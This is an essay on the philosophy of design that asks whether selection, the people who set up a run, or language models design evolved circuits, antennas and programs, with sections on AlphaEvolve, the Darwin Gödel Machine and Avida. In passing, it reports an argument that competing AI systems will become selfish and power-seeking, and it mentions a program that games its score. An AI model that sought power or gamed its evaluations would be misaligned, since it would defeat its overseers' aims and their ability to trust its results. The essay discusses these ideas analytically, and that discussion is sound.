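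Wasserman, a psychologist, collects examples that fit this view. A study of 470 violins found that their sound holes had developed gradually from the round openings of medieval fiddles, and that the changes made the instruments louder. The researchers thought small copying errors could account for the changes, with makers and buyers favouring the louder instruments. Post-it notes began when a 3M chemist accidentally made a weak glue, which took 12 years to become a product nobody had foreseen. Pablo Picasso seems to have accumulated variants of the figures in *Guernica* and chosen among them later, since his sketches did not steadily approach the final versions.

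The evidence is weaker than it looks. Violin makers who deliberately lengthened the sound holes a little at a time, listening after each change, would have left much the same series of instruments as makers who copied badly. Picasso's sketches may support the opposite conclusion about artificial evolution. He varied the figures and selected from them, yet people credit *Guernica* to Picasso, not to selection. By the same reasoning, credit for an evolved circuit might go to whoever decided which circuits to keep. But Thompson made that decision only through a formula and never compared the thousands of circuits himself.

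Campbell's argument therefore removes one objection to calling selection a designer, but it doesn't show that selection is one. It also threatens the whole idea of a designer if pushed further. If selection is the designer instead of Spector because it did the work, then the trial and error in an engineer's head is the designer instead of the engineer. Dennett (2001), in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, acknowledges the worry that if a person is just a few trillion mindless cells, nobody seems to be left to author anything. Wasserman more or less accepts this result. He thinks selection can explain human inventions without appealing to design or intention, which would mean that neither Thompson nor selection designed the circuit, and that nobody designed the lobster trap either.

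Dennett doesn't go that far. He thinks people, unlike selection, can represent their reasons, compare designs that don't exist yet, and see that a worse version now may lead to a better one later. In a passage Wasserman quotes, Dennett contrasts the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, with a termite mound that looks remarkably like it. Gaudí planned his building, but "there is no Gaudí in the termite castle". Thompson planned the task and the scoring, but the circuit's wiring came about more like the mound than the church.

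## The view that design requires an intention directed at the product

Dennett concludes from the power of trial and error that selection is a designer. Wilkins (2011), in *What actually is design?*, accepts that every successful human design rests on past trials but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that human designers also have a plan, the competence to make it work and the tools to carry it out, and that nothing in evolution has a plan. He concludes that there is no design in biology except "between the ears" of the people who study it. He also doubts that anyone can always recognize design by looking, since a primitive stone knife may be indistinguishable from a flake that a falling rock knocked off a cliff.

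If Wilkins is right, a product of evolution can look designed and work well although nobody designed it. This is harder to accept about an antenna that engineers scored, built and bolted to a satellite than about a bat's wing, because the engineers plainly intended something. Whether that makes them the antenna's designers depends on what a designer's intention has to contain.

### What a maker has to intend

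Philosophers usually define an artifact as an object that someone made intentionally for a purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999), Risto Hilpinen says that an object is an artifact if and only if it has an author who intended to make something that fits a description, such as "chair" or "coat". The object's existence and some of its properties must depend on that intention. The object must also fit at least one description of a kind of thing the author meant to make, or the author must at least accept that it does. When a tailor makes a coat, the scraps of cloth on the floor also depend on his intention, but they are not artifacts under this definition because he did not intend to make scraps.

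Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria resemble the scraps, since they would not exist without his experiment but he was not trying to make them. NASA's antenna resembles the coat, because the engineers meant to produce an antenna that met a specification, the result depended on that intention and satisfied it, and they accepted it. Hilpinen's account therefore makes the engineers its authors, which would surprise someone who says that nobody designed it.

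It doesn't follow that they authored everything about it. Hilpinen points out that an object always has many more properties than its maker intended, and the bends in the wire are among the unintended ones. He judges a maker's work by comparing the intention, the result, and the purpose. The contractor's engineers could have gone wrong by intending a shape that did not suit the mission, or by building a different shape from the one they intended. The NASA engineers could not have intended the wrong bends, because they did not intend any particular bends.

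### Design as a plan for use

Vermaas and Houkes (2003) write in *Developing Plans of Use* that engineers usually take designing to mean turning required functions into descriptions of things that perform them. By that definition, NASA's software did the designing, since it turned a list of required signal strengths into a description of a bent-wire antenna.

Vermaas and Houkes think the usual definition leaves out too much. In *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, Houkes (2008) defines designing as working out a "use plan" and communicating it to other people. A use plan is a series of actions with an object by which someone can reach a goal, such as opening the door, starting the engine and releasing the hand brake to drive a car. Describing a new object and how to make it, which Houkes calls product designing, is an optional further step because a plan may need only things that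 already exist. The gardeners who found that beer keeps slugs off vegetables, and told others, were designers in his sense.

People worked out how a spinning satellite would use an antenna to exchange signals with the ground, so they were designing in Houkes's primary sense. The program supplied only part of the optional step. Ray's parasites were not designed in this sense, since nobody had a use in mind for them when they appeared.

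Houkes allows the intention to come after the object. Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong adhesive when he invented the weak glue used on Post-it notes. The glue didn't fit his plan, but it suited another designer's later plan for removable notes, and Houkes counts making either plan as designing. By the same reasoning, someone who later found a use for the citrate-eating bacteria would be a designer, but only of that use.

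*Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) admits that if an artifact is whatever has a place in a use plan, then Jupiter is an artifact, because space engineers use its gravity to speed up probes. It therefore adds that someone must have produced the object intentionally for a purpose, although the purpose may have changed. Aspirin can be a blood thinner even if its makers produced it as a painkiller. But Houkes and Vermaas cannot yet say exactly what intentional production is, and they write that a satisfactory analysis of production is "still in its infancy". It can't just mean physically changing something in order to use it, because a passing probe changes Jupiter's orbit very slightly. This gap matters for evolved products, because everyone agrees that the engineers had a use for the antenna, but not on whether they produced its shape in the relevant sense.

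### Past conditions and expected ones

Perhaps making and selection are too alike for any such analysis to separate them. In *Organisms and Artifacts*, Lewens examines why biologists talk about organisms in terms that suit artifacts. He models both processes and calls the models isomorphic, meaning that each part of one corresponds to a part of the other. In selection, ancestors produce some variants, constraints prevent others from appearing, and selection pressures leave one survivor. In making, a maker draws on her culture to produce some candidate solutions, limits on what she can think of prevent others, and her criteria leave one finished artifact.

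Bamford (2010), in *Representational and Realised Design*, objects that Lewens's model, in which a designer selects among finished designs, doesn't describe how architects work. An architect who chooses an L-shaped plan for a house over a C-shaped one rules out every C-shaped house without having drawn any of them in full. Jørn Utzon did not design several complete versions of the Sydney Opera House and pick one. The model is closer to how photographers work, since they can take many pictures and keep one. It also fits the evolution of antennas, except that photographers look at the pictures themselves, while a program evaluates the antennas.

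Bamford also borrows a contrast from the philosopher Paul Griffiths between a designer, who selects in a "hypothetical environment" made up of the designer's own beliefs, and natural selection, which takes place in the real environment. The designer of an old racing car, for example, chose a tapered tail to reduce drag, but it didn't. Artificial evolution can take place in either kind of environment. NASA's antennas competed in a simulation, which encoded beliefs about radio waves. Thompson's circuits competed on a real chip, and the winner used properties of the chip that nobody had thought about.

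On the University of Queensland's *Philosophy of design* page, Bamford adds a difference in timing. An echidna's coat reflects past conditions, while people choose a building for conditions they expect. Within a run of artificial evolution, selection depends only on past performance. Thompson's circuits survived because of scores they had already earned at the temperatures where they were tested, and the best one failed at other temperatures. But the people who set up the run choose the test for conditions they expect, as the NASA engineers did when they scored antennas for an orbit in which none had flown. Artificial evolution therefore involves foresight, but only in the choice of test.

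### Functions with and without a maker

In a review of Lewens's book, Wouters doubts that the comparison with making things explains how biologists talk about functions. He thinks they talk this way because they want to understand how an organism is organised. If functions don't depend on design, someone who thinks nobody designed the inside of Thompson's circuit can still say what its parts are for.

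In Ruth Millikan's theory, a thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do, so a thing that can't perform its proper function is malfunctioning. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes the two ways a thing can get a proper function on this theory. A *direct* proper function comes from a history of copying. Earlier things of the same kind were copied because they had some effect, and the function is now to produce that effect.

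A thing gets a *derived* proper function from whatever produced it, if the producer's own function is to make things for a purpose. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. The shade has no history of selection, but the mechanism that produced it does. That mechanism's function is to match the animal to its surroundings, so the new shade is for camouflage. Millikan thinks that human intentions work the same way, because they evolved to produce things that serve our purposes. If you set out to make a completely new type of can opener and it doesn't work, it is still supposed to open cans.

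An evolved program or circuit can have both derived and direct functions. Telling two tones apart is a derived function of Thompson's circuit because he wanted the circuit to do it. It is also a direct function because the circuit's ancestors left more copies when they responded differently to the tones. The circuit's unconnected cells have only a direct function, adjusting the timing of nearby signals, because Thompson had no intention about those cells in particular. Someone who thinks design requires an intention can say that these cells are for adjusting the timing, but that nobody designed them to do it.

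Karen Neander thinks that artifacts don't need such a history. She says it is enough "if the designer believes or hopes" that the artifact will have the effect and selects it for that purpose.

### Whether blind selection can select for anything

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that only something with a mind can select a trait *for* a purpose. He made the argument in articles from 2007 onwards and in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Some traits always occur together. Polar bears, for example, are white and also match their surroundings. As long as the surroundings are snow, the same bears survive whichever of these traits helps them. Fodor concluded that the history of which bears survived cannot make it true that selection was for one trait and not the other. A breeder can want white bears without caring about snow, and this settles which trait the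 breeder is selecting for, but nature has no mind and so cannot settle it this way. A law about which traits succeed could also settle it, but Fodor thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the animal and where it lives.

Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, makes the related point that nothing in the evolution of cheetahs specified speed. Any reproductive advantage would have been enough, and stealth or a different metabolism might have provided one. People can say that the design was "for speed" only afterwards.

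Elliott Sober had already drawn the distinction that he and others used against Fodor. In a 1984 book he described a toy that contains balls of different sizes on a series of levels, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are also the only green ones, reach the lowest level. Even if nobody has ever thought about it, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small, because size determines which balls get through the holes and colour makes no difference.

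Sober's distinction makes the question about the bears a question about causes. If a white bear on dark rock would go hungry because seals could see it coming, then matching the surroundings helps the bears. Fodor could still ask what makes this true if no law covers the case, but most philosophers of biology thought that causes were enough. In software, his demand for a law is easy to meet, because the fitness function is a law about which candidates win, and anyone can use it to score a candidate that never occurred in the run.

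Sober's distinction suggests what to say when a breeder wants one thing and the test measures another, although this is an inference from his argument, since neither he nor Fodor was writing about fitness functions. Suppose a breeder wants fast dogs and always breeds from the winners of races on a track where every bend goes left. The breeder may end up with dogs whose slightly uneven legs make them very good on left-hand bends and mediocre on the straight. Although the breeder wanted speed, the races selected for winning on that track, because a dog that was faster on the straight but clumsy on the bends would have lost.

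Fodor's breeder example therefore shows less than Fodor thought. A breeder's intention determines what the breeder is *trying* to select for, but it affects the animals only through the choice of which ones mate. A breeder who watches the dogs can at least notice the problem and change the track, but a program applies its score whatever its author meant. The same score would have given two engineers the same circuit, even if one had wanted it to work on any copy of Thompson's chip and the other had wanted it to work only in that corner of that chip.

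In Millikan's terms, the uneven legs have the direct function of getting round left-hand bends, while the breeder's wish gives the dogs the derived function of being fast. A dog can fulfil the direct function perfectly and fail at the derived one, and so can a program that games its score. The example supports the view that design requires an intention, since it would be odd to say the breeder designed the uneven legs. It also counts against Fodor, because the legs are clearly for something the breeder never had in mind.

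### How specific the intention must be

Lenski intended to produce bacteria that had evolved in a flask, and Ray intended to produce structures he had not planned. Both succeeded, but intentions this vague were almost certain to be fulfilled. At the other extreme, if designers had to intend every detail of a product, no product would count as designed.

The hard case is an intention to get "something that meets this requirement". This intention has some content, because most candidates fail to meet the requirement. But a customer who orders a chair that can hold 150 kilograms has the same kind of intention and isn't the chair's designer. The philosopher Amie Thomasson, in a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires a maker to have a substantive concept of the kind of thing in question and to intend to realise it by giving the object the relevant features. The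 NASA engineers did this when they chose a single unbranched arm, but they didn't do it for the bends.

*Artifacts and mind-dependence* (2021) argues that something is an artifact of a certain kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make that kind of thing, and that automated production is no exception. A factory can make chairs that no worker thinks about because someone earlier intended there to be chairs. The creators of an evolutionary system could likewise claim that they intended its products. However, whoever sets up the factory already knows what the chairs will look like, while the creators of an evolutionary system may not know what it will produce.

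Creators may have to be more specific about products that are harder to evolve. Toffoli asks what it would take to evolve a camera. The fitness function would have to reward intermediate steps in the right order, so whoever wrote it would need to know what a camera might look like and how to make one. They would then have already done much of the design work they were using evolution to avoid.

How specific an intention is at the start may matter less than whether it becomes more specific. An architect's first sketch leaves many possibilities open, and each later decision narrows them until the architect intends one particular building. Thompson's circuits changed over thousands of generations, but he wanted the same thing throughout. Someone who breeds biomorphs starts with no plan but is more like the architect, because they make each choice in response to the figures on the screen.

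Drug screening can combine an intention to make a particular compound with an intention to find a particular effect. In 1909 Sahachiro Hata, working in Paul Ehrlich's laboratory in Frankfurt, tested a series of arsenic compounds and found that number 606, which became the drug Salvarsan, cured syphilis in rabbits. The laboratory's chemists had made the compound on purpose, and Hata was looking for a cure. But nobody had made number 606 because they had reason to expect it to work where others in the series failed. People generally say that the laboratory discovered the drug's effect, not that it designed the compound to have it. A connection between the two intentions seems to be missing, as it is for the bends in the antenna.

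Bamford is more willing to call this kind of search design. He thinks the first person to wear a safety pin as an earring was a designer, and that students who search a beach for something that can hold papers in place other than by its weight are working on a design problem. Picking up a heavy rock for a paperweight doesn't count because, unlike screening, it involves no problem and no new solution. But the students design a way of holding papers, not the driftwood they use. By the same reasoning, Hata would have designed a treatment but not the molecule used in it.

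In one respect, artificial evolution is more creative than screening existing compounds. The compounds Hata tested had already been made, but the mutations in Arnold's improved enzyme came together only because she started each round from the best variant of the previous one. "Discovery" is therefore not quite the right word for what she did, even if "design" isn't either.

When something arises by accident, the question is whether a later intention can make it designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a path that people wore into the ground unintentionally with an identical one that someone made deliberately by walking back and forth. If only the deliberate path is an artifact, it is unclear what would turn the other into one. Noticing and approving of it might be enough, or someone might have to sweep it. Lenski's team did more than approve of the citrate-eating bacteria,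 since it restarted the population and kept it going. People now maintain the population on purpose, but that doesn't explain why the transporter gene ended up next to its new promoter.

Even young children can take such histories into account. In an experiment that Susan Gelman and Paul Bloom published in 2000, three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults saw simple objects, such as a newspaper folded into the shape of a hat. The researchers described each object as either made on purpose or the result of an accident. In every age group, people were more likely to use a name like "hat" when they heard that the object was made on purpose, and a name like "newspaper" when they heard that it was an accident.

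The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites other evidence that children start using ideas about intention and function quite late when they sort things, and that younger children rely more on shape and movement. The findings may be compatible, because Gelman and Bloom told the children how each object had come about. Their experiment shows that three-year-olds can use this information, but not that they would look for it. It also provides little evidence about evolved products, because nobody in its stories deliberately sets up a process and then accepts a hat that they could not have folded. People who heard such a story might call the object a hat, just as everyone calls NASA's antenna an antenna, and still disagree about whether anyone had designed its shape.

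## The view that design is shared and comes in degrees

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin leads up to natural selection through cases in which people intend less and less. He begins with methodical selection, in which a breeder such as Sebright has a particular feather or beak in mind and breeds towards it. In unconscious selection, people breed from their best animals and change the breed without meaning to. Darwin's example is two flocks of Leicester sheep, which Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess had bred from the same pure stock for more than fifty years, and which had come to look like different varieties. He then turns to natural selection, in which nobody is trying to breed anything.

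In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that the underlying process is the same in all three cases, whether or not a person does the selecting. If Sebright partly designed his pigeons and nobody designed the wild rock dove, Buckley and Burgess's flocks are somewhere in between. The two breeders decided which sheep bred, and their decisions made the flocks differ, but neither wanted the difference. Darwin thought that a breeder who selects for one trait will almost certainly change others by accident, so it is hard to draw a sharp line even between these two and Sebright.

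### Dimensions of design

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents. Leicester sheep, Thompson's circuits and Ray's parasites all meet these conditions. But the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in a 2009 book that populations can be more or less Darwinian. He compared them along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals are copied, how smoothly fitness changes between similar variants, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich list some marginal cases, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves without varying, and empires, which compete and grow without clearly reproducing.

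A process can be less Darwinian without being any closer to design. If a flood kills half a herd at random, luck decides which animals breed, but nobody has designed anything. Dennett adapted Godfrey-Smith's space to human culture in 2017, using three dimensions that have more to do with design:

- whether the product comes from an overall plan (top-down) or builds up from small changes (bottom-up)
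- whether the search for new variants is directed or random
- how much anyone involved comprehends.

Ray's parasites are near one corner of this space because they arose bottom-up from random errors that nobody understood until later. The contractor's antenna is near the opposite corner. NASA's evolved antenna falls between them because random changes produced its bends, but the engineers understood radio waves and planned the single arm. Dennett thought much of human culture had moved from the first corner towards the second as people began to codify and improve languages, laws and musical instruments that had first developed with little oversight.

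In a 2007 essay, the anthropologist Dan Sperber used seedless grapes to question the line between natural things and artifacts. Wild vines reproduce when animals eat the fruit and carry off the seeds. A seedless vine can't do this, but growers plant cuttings from it because people like the fruit. People preserve seedlessness for their own purposes, and it also helps the vine multiply, so it has both the function of an artifact and a biological function. There doesn't seem to be a good answer to whether the trait belongs to nature or to the growers.

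### Intelligence in variation and in selection

Boudry and Friederich argue that intelligence can enter an evolutionary process in two places. People can direct the variation, by proposing changes they expect to help, or they can guide the selection. The paper is mainly a response to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition between AI systems meets Lewontin's conditions and will therefore favour selfish, power-seeking systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or did not breed from them.

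They call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated animal need not be tame, because some people have bred dogs to fight. Lenski's bacteria live entirely in a laboratory, but they are a poor example of domestication in this sense because the researchers decide how many cells go into the next flask, but normally not which ones.

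Boudry and Friederich think that guiding selection matters more than directing variation. This is plausible for their question, which is what traits a population will end up with, but less plausible as an account of who designed something. If an architect draws three houses and a client picks one, the architect designed the house, even though the client did all the selecting.

Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, also compares designers with breeders. A breeder wants rabbits with certain markings and a designer wants a product with certain properties, but neither fully controls the result. Brey is right about this, but the comparison obscures a difference in what the two contribute. Brey's designer mainly supplies variation by proposing new products, and buyers, sellers and regulators then largely determine which ones survive. Breeders mostly select from whatever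 animals are born.

In Thompson's experiment the variation was random, so any intelligence had to come from the set-up and the scoring. If something instead proposes changes that are likely to work, it is arguably doing some of the designing too.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve gets its changes from language models. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the system works as follows:

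1. A user writes evaluation code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The user also supplies the starting program and marks the parts that may change.
2. The software picks a parent program from a database and puts it in a prompt, along with other earlier programs, their scores, and any advice, equations or papers the user has added.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. The system used two versions of Google's Gemini, a fast one that produced many ideas and a more capable one that produced fewer but better ones.
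4. The software makes the edits, runs the evaluation code, stores the new program with its scores, and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that Strassen's is valuable because people can apply it repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, which they could not do with those methods. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known results for 13 other sizes of matrix. On a separate set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75%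 of cases and beat it in about 20%.

In the matrix work, the researchers, the model and selection all contributed to one feature of the evolved search program. The researchers needed exact methods, so their evaluation code rounded every number in a candidate method to the nearest whole or half number, and their prompt asked the model for solutions close to whole numbers. The evolved program contained a new penalty for numbers that were far from whole or half numbers. The researchers had supplied the aim, the model wrote the code for the penalty, and selection kept it.

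Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied the system to 67 problems. Mostly they evolved programs that search for answers, rather than the answers themselves, and scored each program by the best answer it found in a fixed time. One slow request to a language model could therefore produce a program that searched millions of candidates with little compute. The mathematicians chose the problem, the model wrote the search program, and the program found the answer, so neither the mathematicians nor the model had to think of it.

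Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of AI chips, and that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own claims, but similar systems now exist outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

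### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve, the software that runs the evolution stays the same while the programs change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved the programs that make the changes. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the new version will be better. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version instead.

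It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The researchers wrote this agent and gave it only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own failures, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The resulting agent goes into the archive if it can still edit code.

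After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample of SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt. These ideas would not surprise a programmer, but the researchers had not put them in.

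Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the run. It solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code. The model was the same in both tests, so the improvement must have come from the evolved code.

The researchers still decided how the system chose parents and which agents it kept. Some successors give the evolving agents more control over the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, systems in which the agents can also edit the procedure for making modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, guides evolution by a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants instead of just its own score.

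### Dividing up the contributions

The contributions to each system can be listed roughly like this:

| Source | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| People who set up the run | Evaluation code, starting program, advice in the prompt, rules for choosing parents | First agent and its tools, choice of test, rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring |
| People whose work the model learned from | Programming languages, known algorithms, common tricks | The same, and probably some of the test problems |
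| The language model | Edits suited to a particular program | Diagnosis of failures, ideas for features, code for them |
| Selection | Which edits later programs build on | Which agents have offspring, and so which features accumulate |

It is much harder to say how large each share is. Accounts differ even on how much work people put into setting up a run. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took them up to a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Both can be true, since learning what an evaluator should reward may take much longer than writing one.

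The model's share of the design is substantial. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But what the model contributes is hard to separate from what it learned from human programmers, because a model that had never seen human code could not do the job.

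Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs, of 100 attempts each, from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The chain of parents from the starting program to the best one was typically six programs long on mathematical problems and four on programming problems, whereas Thompson's circuits evolved for 5,000 generations. Selection is less plausibly the designer when a few large, well-informed edits produce the result than when it accumulates thousands of blind ones.

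Much of the later progress in these runs may also have been fine-tuning. The researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard method to adjust only the numbers in them, such as step sizes. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. About 30% of the lines of code that models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

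Pelleriti and colleagues also gave models the prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. This is a generous reading, because the prompt included the parent program, and a new program could score quite well just by staying close to it. Still, the experiment suggests that the exact form of a winning program is partly luck, as it was with Sims's swimmers.

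### Whether neural networks are grown

The language models in these systems are themselves products that nobody specified in detail. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. People choose the network's general structure, the training examples and a measure of error. A procedure called gradient descent then sets the weights. It works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction:

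new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error

After many such steps, the network may be able to translate French or write software, and nobody has chosen any individual weight.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, often says that such systems are grown more than built. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, repeated this in a 2025 essay. He compared training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where people set the conditions but can't predict or easily explain the exact structure that results. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a similar contrast in a book from the same year.

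The comparison with growing a plant is accurate for the weights. Boudry and Friederich similarly compare today's engineers with early breeders, who knew nothing about genes and sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes. But "grown" can understate the human share of the design. A seed already contains most of what it needs to become a plant, whereas an untrained network contains random numbers, and people decide what it will learn from and what counts as an error. They can also train it further if they don't like how it behaves.

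If networks are grown, it is tempting to say that gradient descent is a form of selection. Both processes keep small changes that improve a score, and both can produce working parts that nobody planned. There is also a mathematical connection. Suppose a program makes many copies of a network, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and measures the errors. If the changes are independent, average zero and have variance σ², then:

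average of (change × resulting increase in error) ≈ σ² × slope of the error

Moving the network opposite to this average is therefore roughly the same as a step of gradient descent. Random variation and scoring can replace the gradient calculation, though they usually need many more trials.

However, ordinary gradient descent doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions. It adjusts one network, not a population of networks that reproduce and compete. The changes aren't random, because the procedure calculates them from the error. The error can fall without selection, just as a ball can roll downhill without being selected for its position. Selection in the full sense happens at another level, when companies train several networks, test them, and decide which to release or develop further.

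The case against calling gradient descent a form of selection is therefore stronger, but this may not matter much for the question of design. Someone who thinks selection designed Thompson's circuit because it found an arrangement Thompson did not have in mind should probably say something similar about gradient descent. Trained networks also show why Dennett needed more than one dimension, because their training is bottom-up and highly directed, but the procedure that directs it has no comprehension.

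### Where to draw the line

Saying that design comes in degrees can look like a way of avoiding the question. A patent application has to name inventors, and a court has to decide whether a defendant is liable at all before it can decide how much they owe, so "to some extent" doesn't answer either question. The several dimensions of Dennett's space make this worse, because they don't produce a single ranking. A person who breeds biomorphs makes every selection but has no influence on the mutations, while an AlphaEvolve user may never look at most of the candidates but can give the model advice about what to change. Dennett's space doesn't determine which of them did more of the designing.

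One reply is that people routinely draw lines on a continuous scale, in different places for different purposes. Children mature gradually, but the law can let them drive at one age and vote at another. Brey makes a similar suggestion about explanations of technology. If someone asks why a pan has a curved handle, it helps to say that the designer wanted it to be easy to grip. If they ask why one kind of technology replaced another, the designer's intentions explain much less, because many other people and events affected the outcome. For NASA's antenna, this means crediting the engineers when explaining why it radiates well at 70 degrees, and the history of selection when explaining why a particular wire bends to the left.

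The purpose can also determine which dimensions matter. Someone deciding who should have prevented an accident will care about control, while someone deciding who had an original idea will care more about where the variation came from. But the scale doesn't determine how much contribution counts as design for either purpose, and people with something at stake will want to move the threshold. A company may say that it designed an evolved product when it wants a patent, and that nobody designed it when the product injures someone. It could be right both times, but only if it can explain why a contribution large enough to earn the patent is too small to make it responsible for the injury.

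## Where the useful information comes from

A list of who contributed what to an evolved program doesn't show how much each of them contributed. One proposal, from the intelligent design movement, is to trace the useful information in the program back to its source. If the people who set up the run put it there, they look like the program's authors, and evolution only brought out what they had written. If it appeared during the run, their claim to authorship is weaker. Members of the movement applied this proposal to Avida, a software world in which self-copying programs earn processor time by performing logical operations.

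### The Avida experiment

Lenski, who founded the twelve populations of bacteria, also kept digital populations in Avida. He told Discover (2005) that an hour with the software gave him more information than years of work on bacteria. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Nature, 2003), Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and colleagues used Avida to follow the evolution of a complicated ability one mutation at a time. Pennock is the philosopher who argued that a Darwinian process can make discoveries.

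Each population started as 3,600 copies of a program that the researchers had written by hand. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 were needed for it to copy itself efficiently and 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of being replaced by a different one when it was copied, and occasionally a copy gained or lost an instruction.

Only one of Avida's 26 kinds of instruction, nand, performs any logic. It takes two strings of 32 ones and zeros and gives a 0 wherever both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. Devosoft's *Design of Logic Environments*, a guide by Avida's developers, explains that they supplied nand because nands alone can build every other logical operation. So they knew before the first run that everything they rewarded was possible.

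The software sped up any program whose output exactly matched the answer to one of nine operations, and the reward doubled with each extra nand an operation requires. NOT and NAND, which need one nand each, doubled a program's speed. The hardest operation, EQU, which gives a 1 wherever the two inputs agree, needs at least five nands and multiplied a program's speed by 32. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and they kept it out of the experiment.

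No single mutation of the ancestor can produce even the simplest of the nine operations. Nevertheless, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU.

The researchers examined one of these lineages in detail. It took 111 steps, each producing an offspring that differed from its parent, to reach EQU. Of those steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them stopped it from performing EQU.

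That last result explains much of the attention the experiment received. Michael Behe, a biochemist in the intelligent design movement, calls a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when it loses any of them. He argued that such systems are an obstacle to Darwinian evolution. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004) points out that the evolved EQU programs fit his definition exactly.

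The researchers then ran ten populations in each of 36 further environments, where they stopped rewarding one or two of the eight simpler operations. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%, against 46% with all the rewards, a difference that could be due to chance). No particular intermediate step was indispensable. Even in the original experiment, each of the simpler operations was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 first EQU programs. But when the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although these populations produced more variants on average than those with all the rewards (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

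### Measuring the help in bits

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, propose a way to measure how much help a search gets. William Dembski is a mathematician and philosopher and a leading advocate of intelligent design, and Robert Marks is an engineer. Let p be the chance that a blind search succeeds, and q the chance that the assisted search does. Then:

active information = log₂(q/p)

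Their first example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from zero to nine. Someone with eight tries has 8 chances in 100,000 of opening it. If they learn that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and their chance rises 32-fold, to 8 in 3,125. The tip therefore provides log₂ 32, or 5, bits of information. A false tip would make the figure negative.

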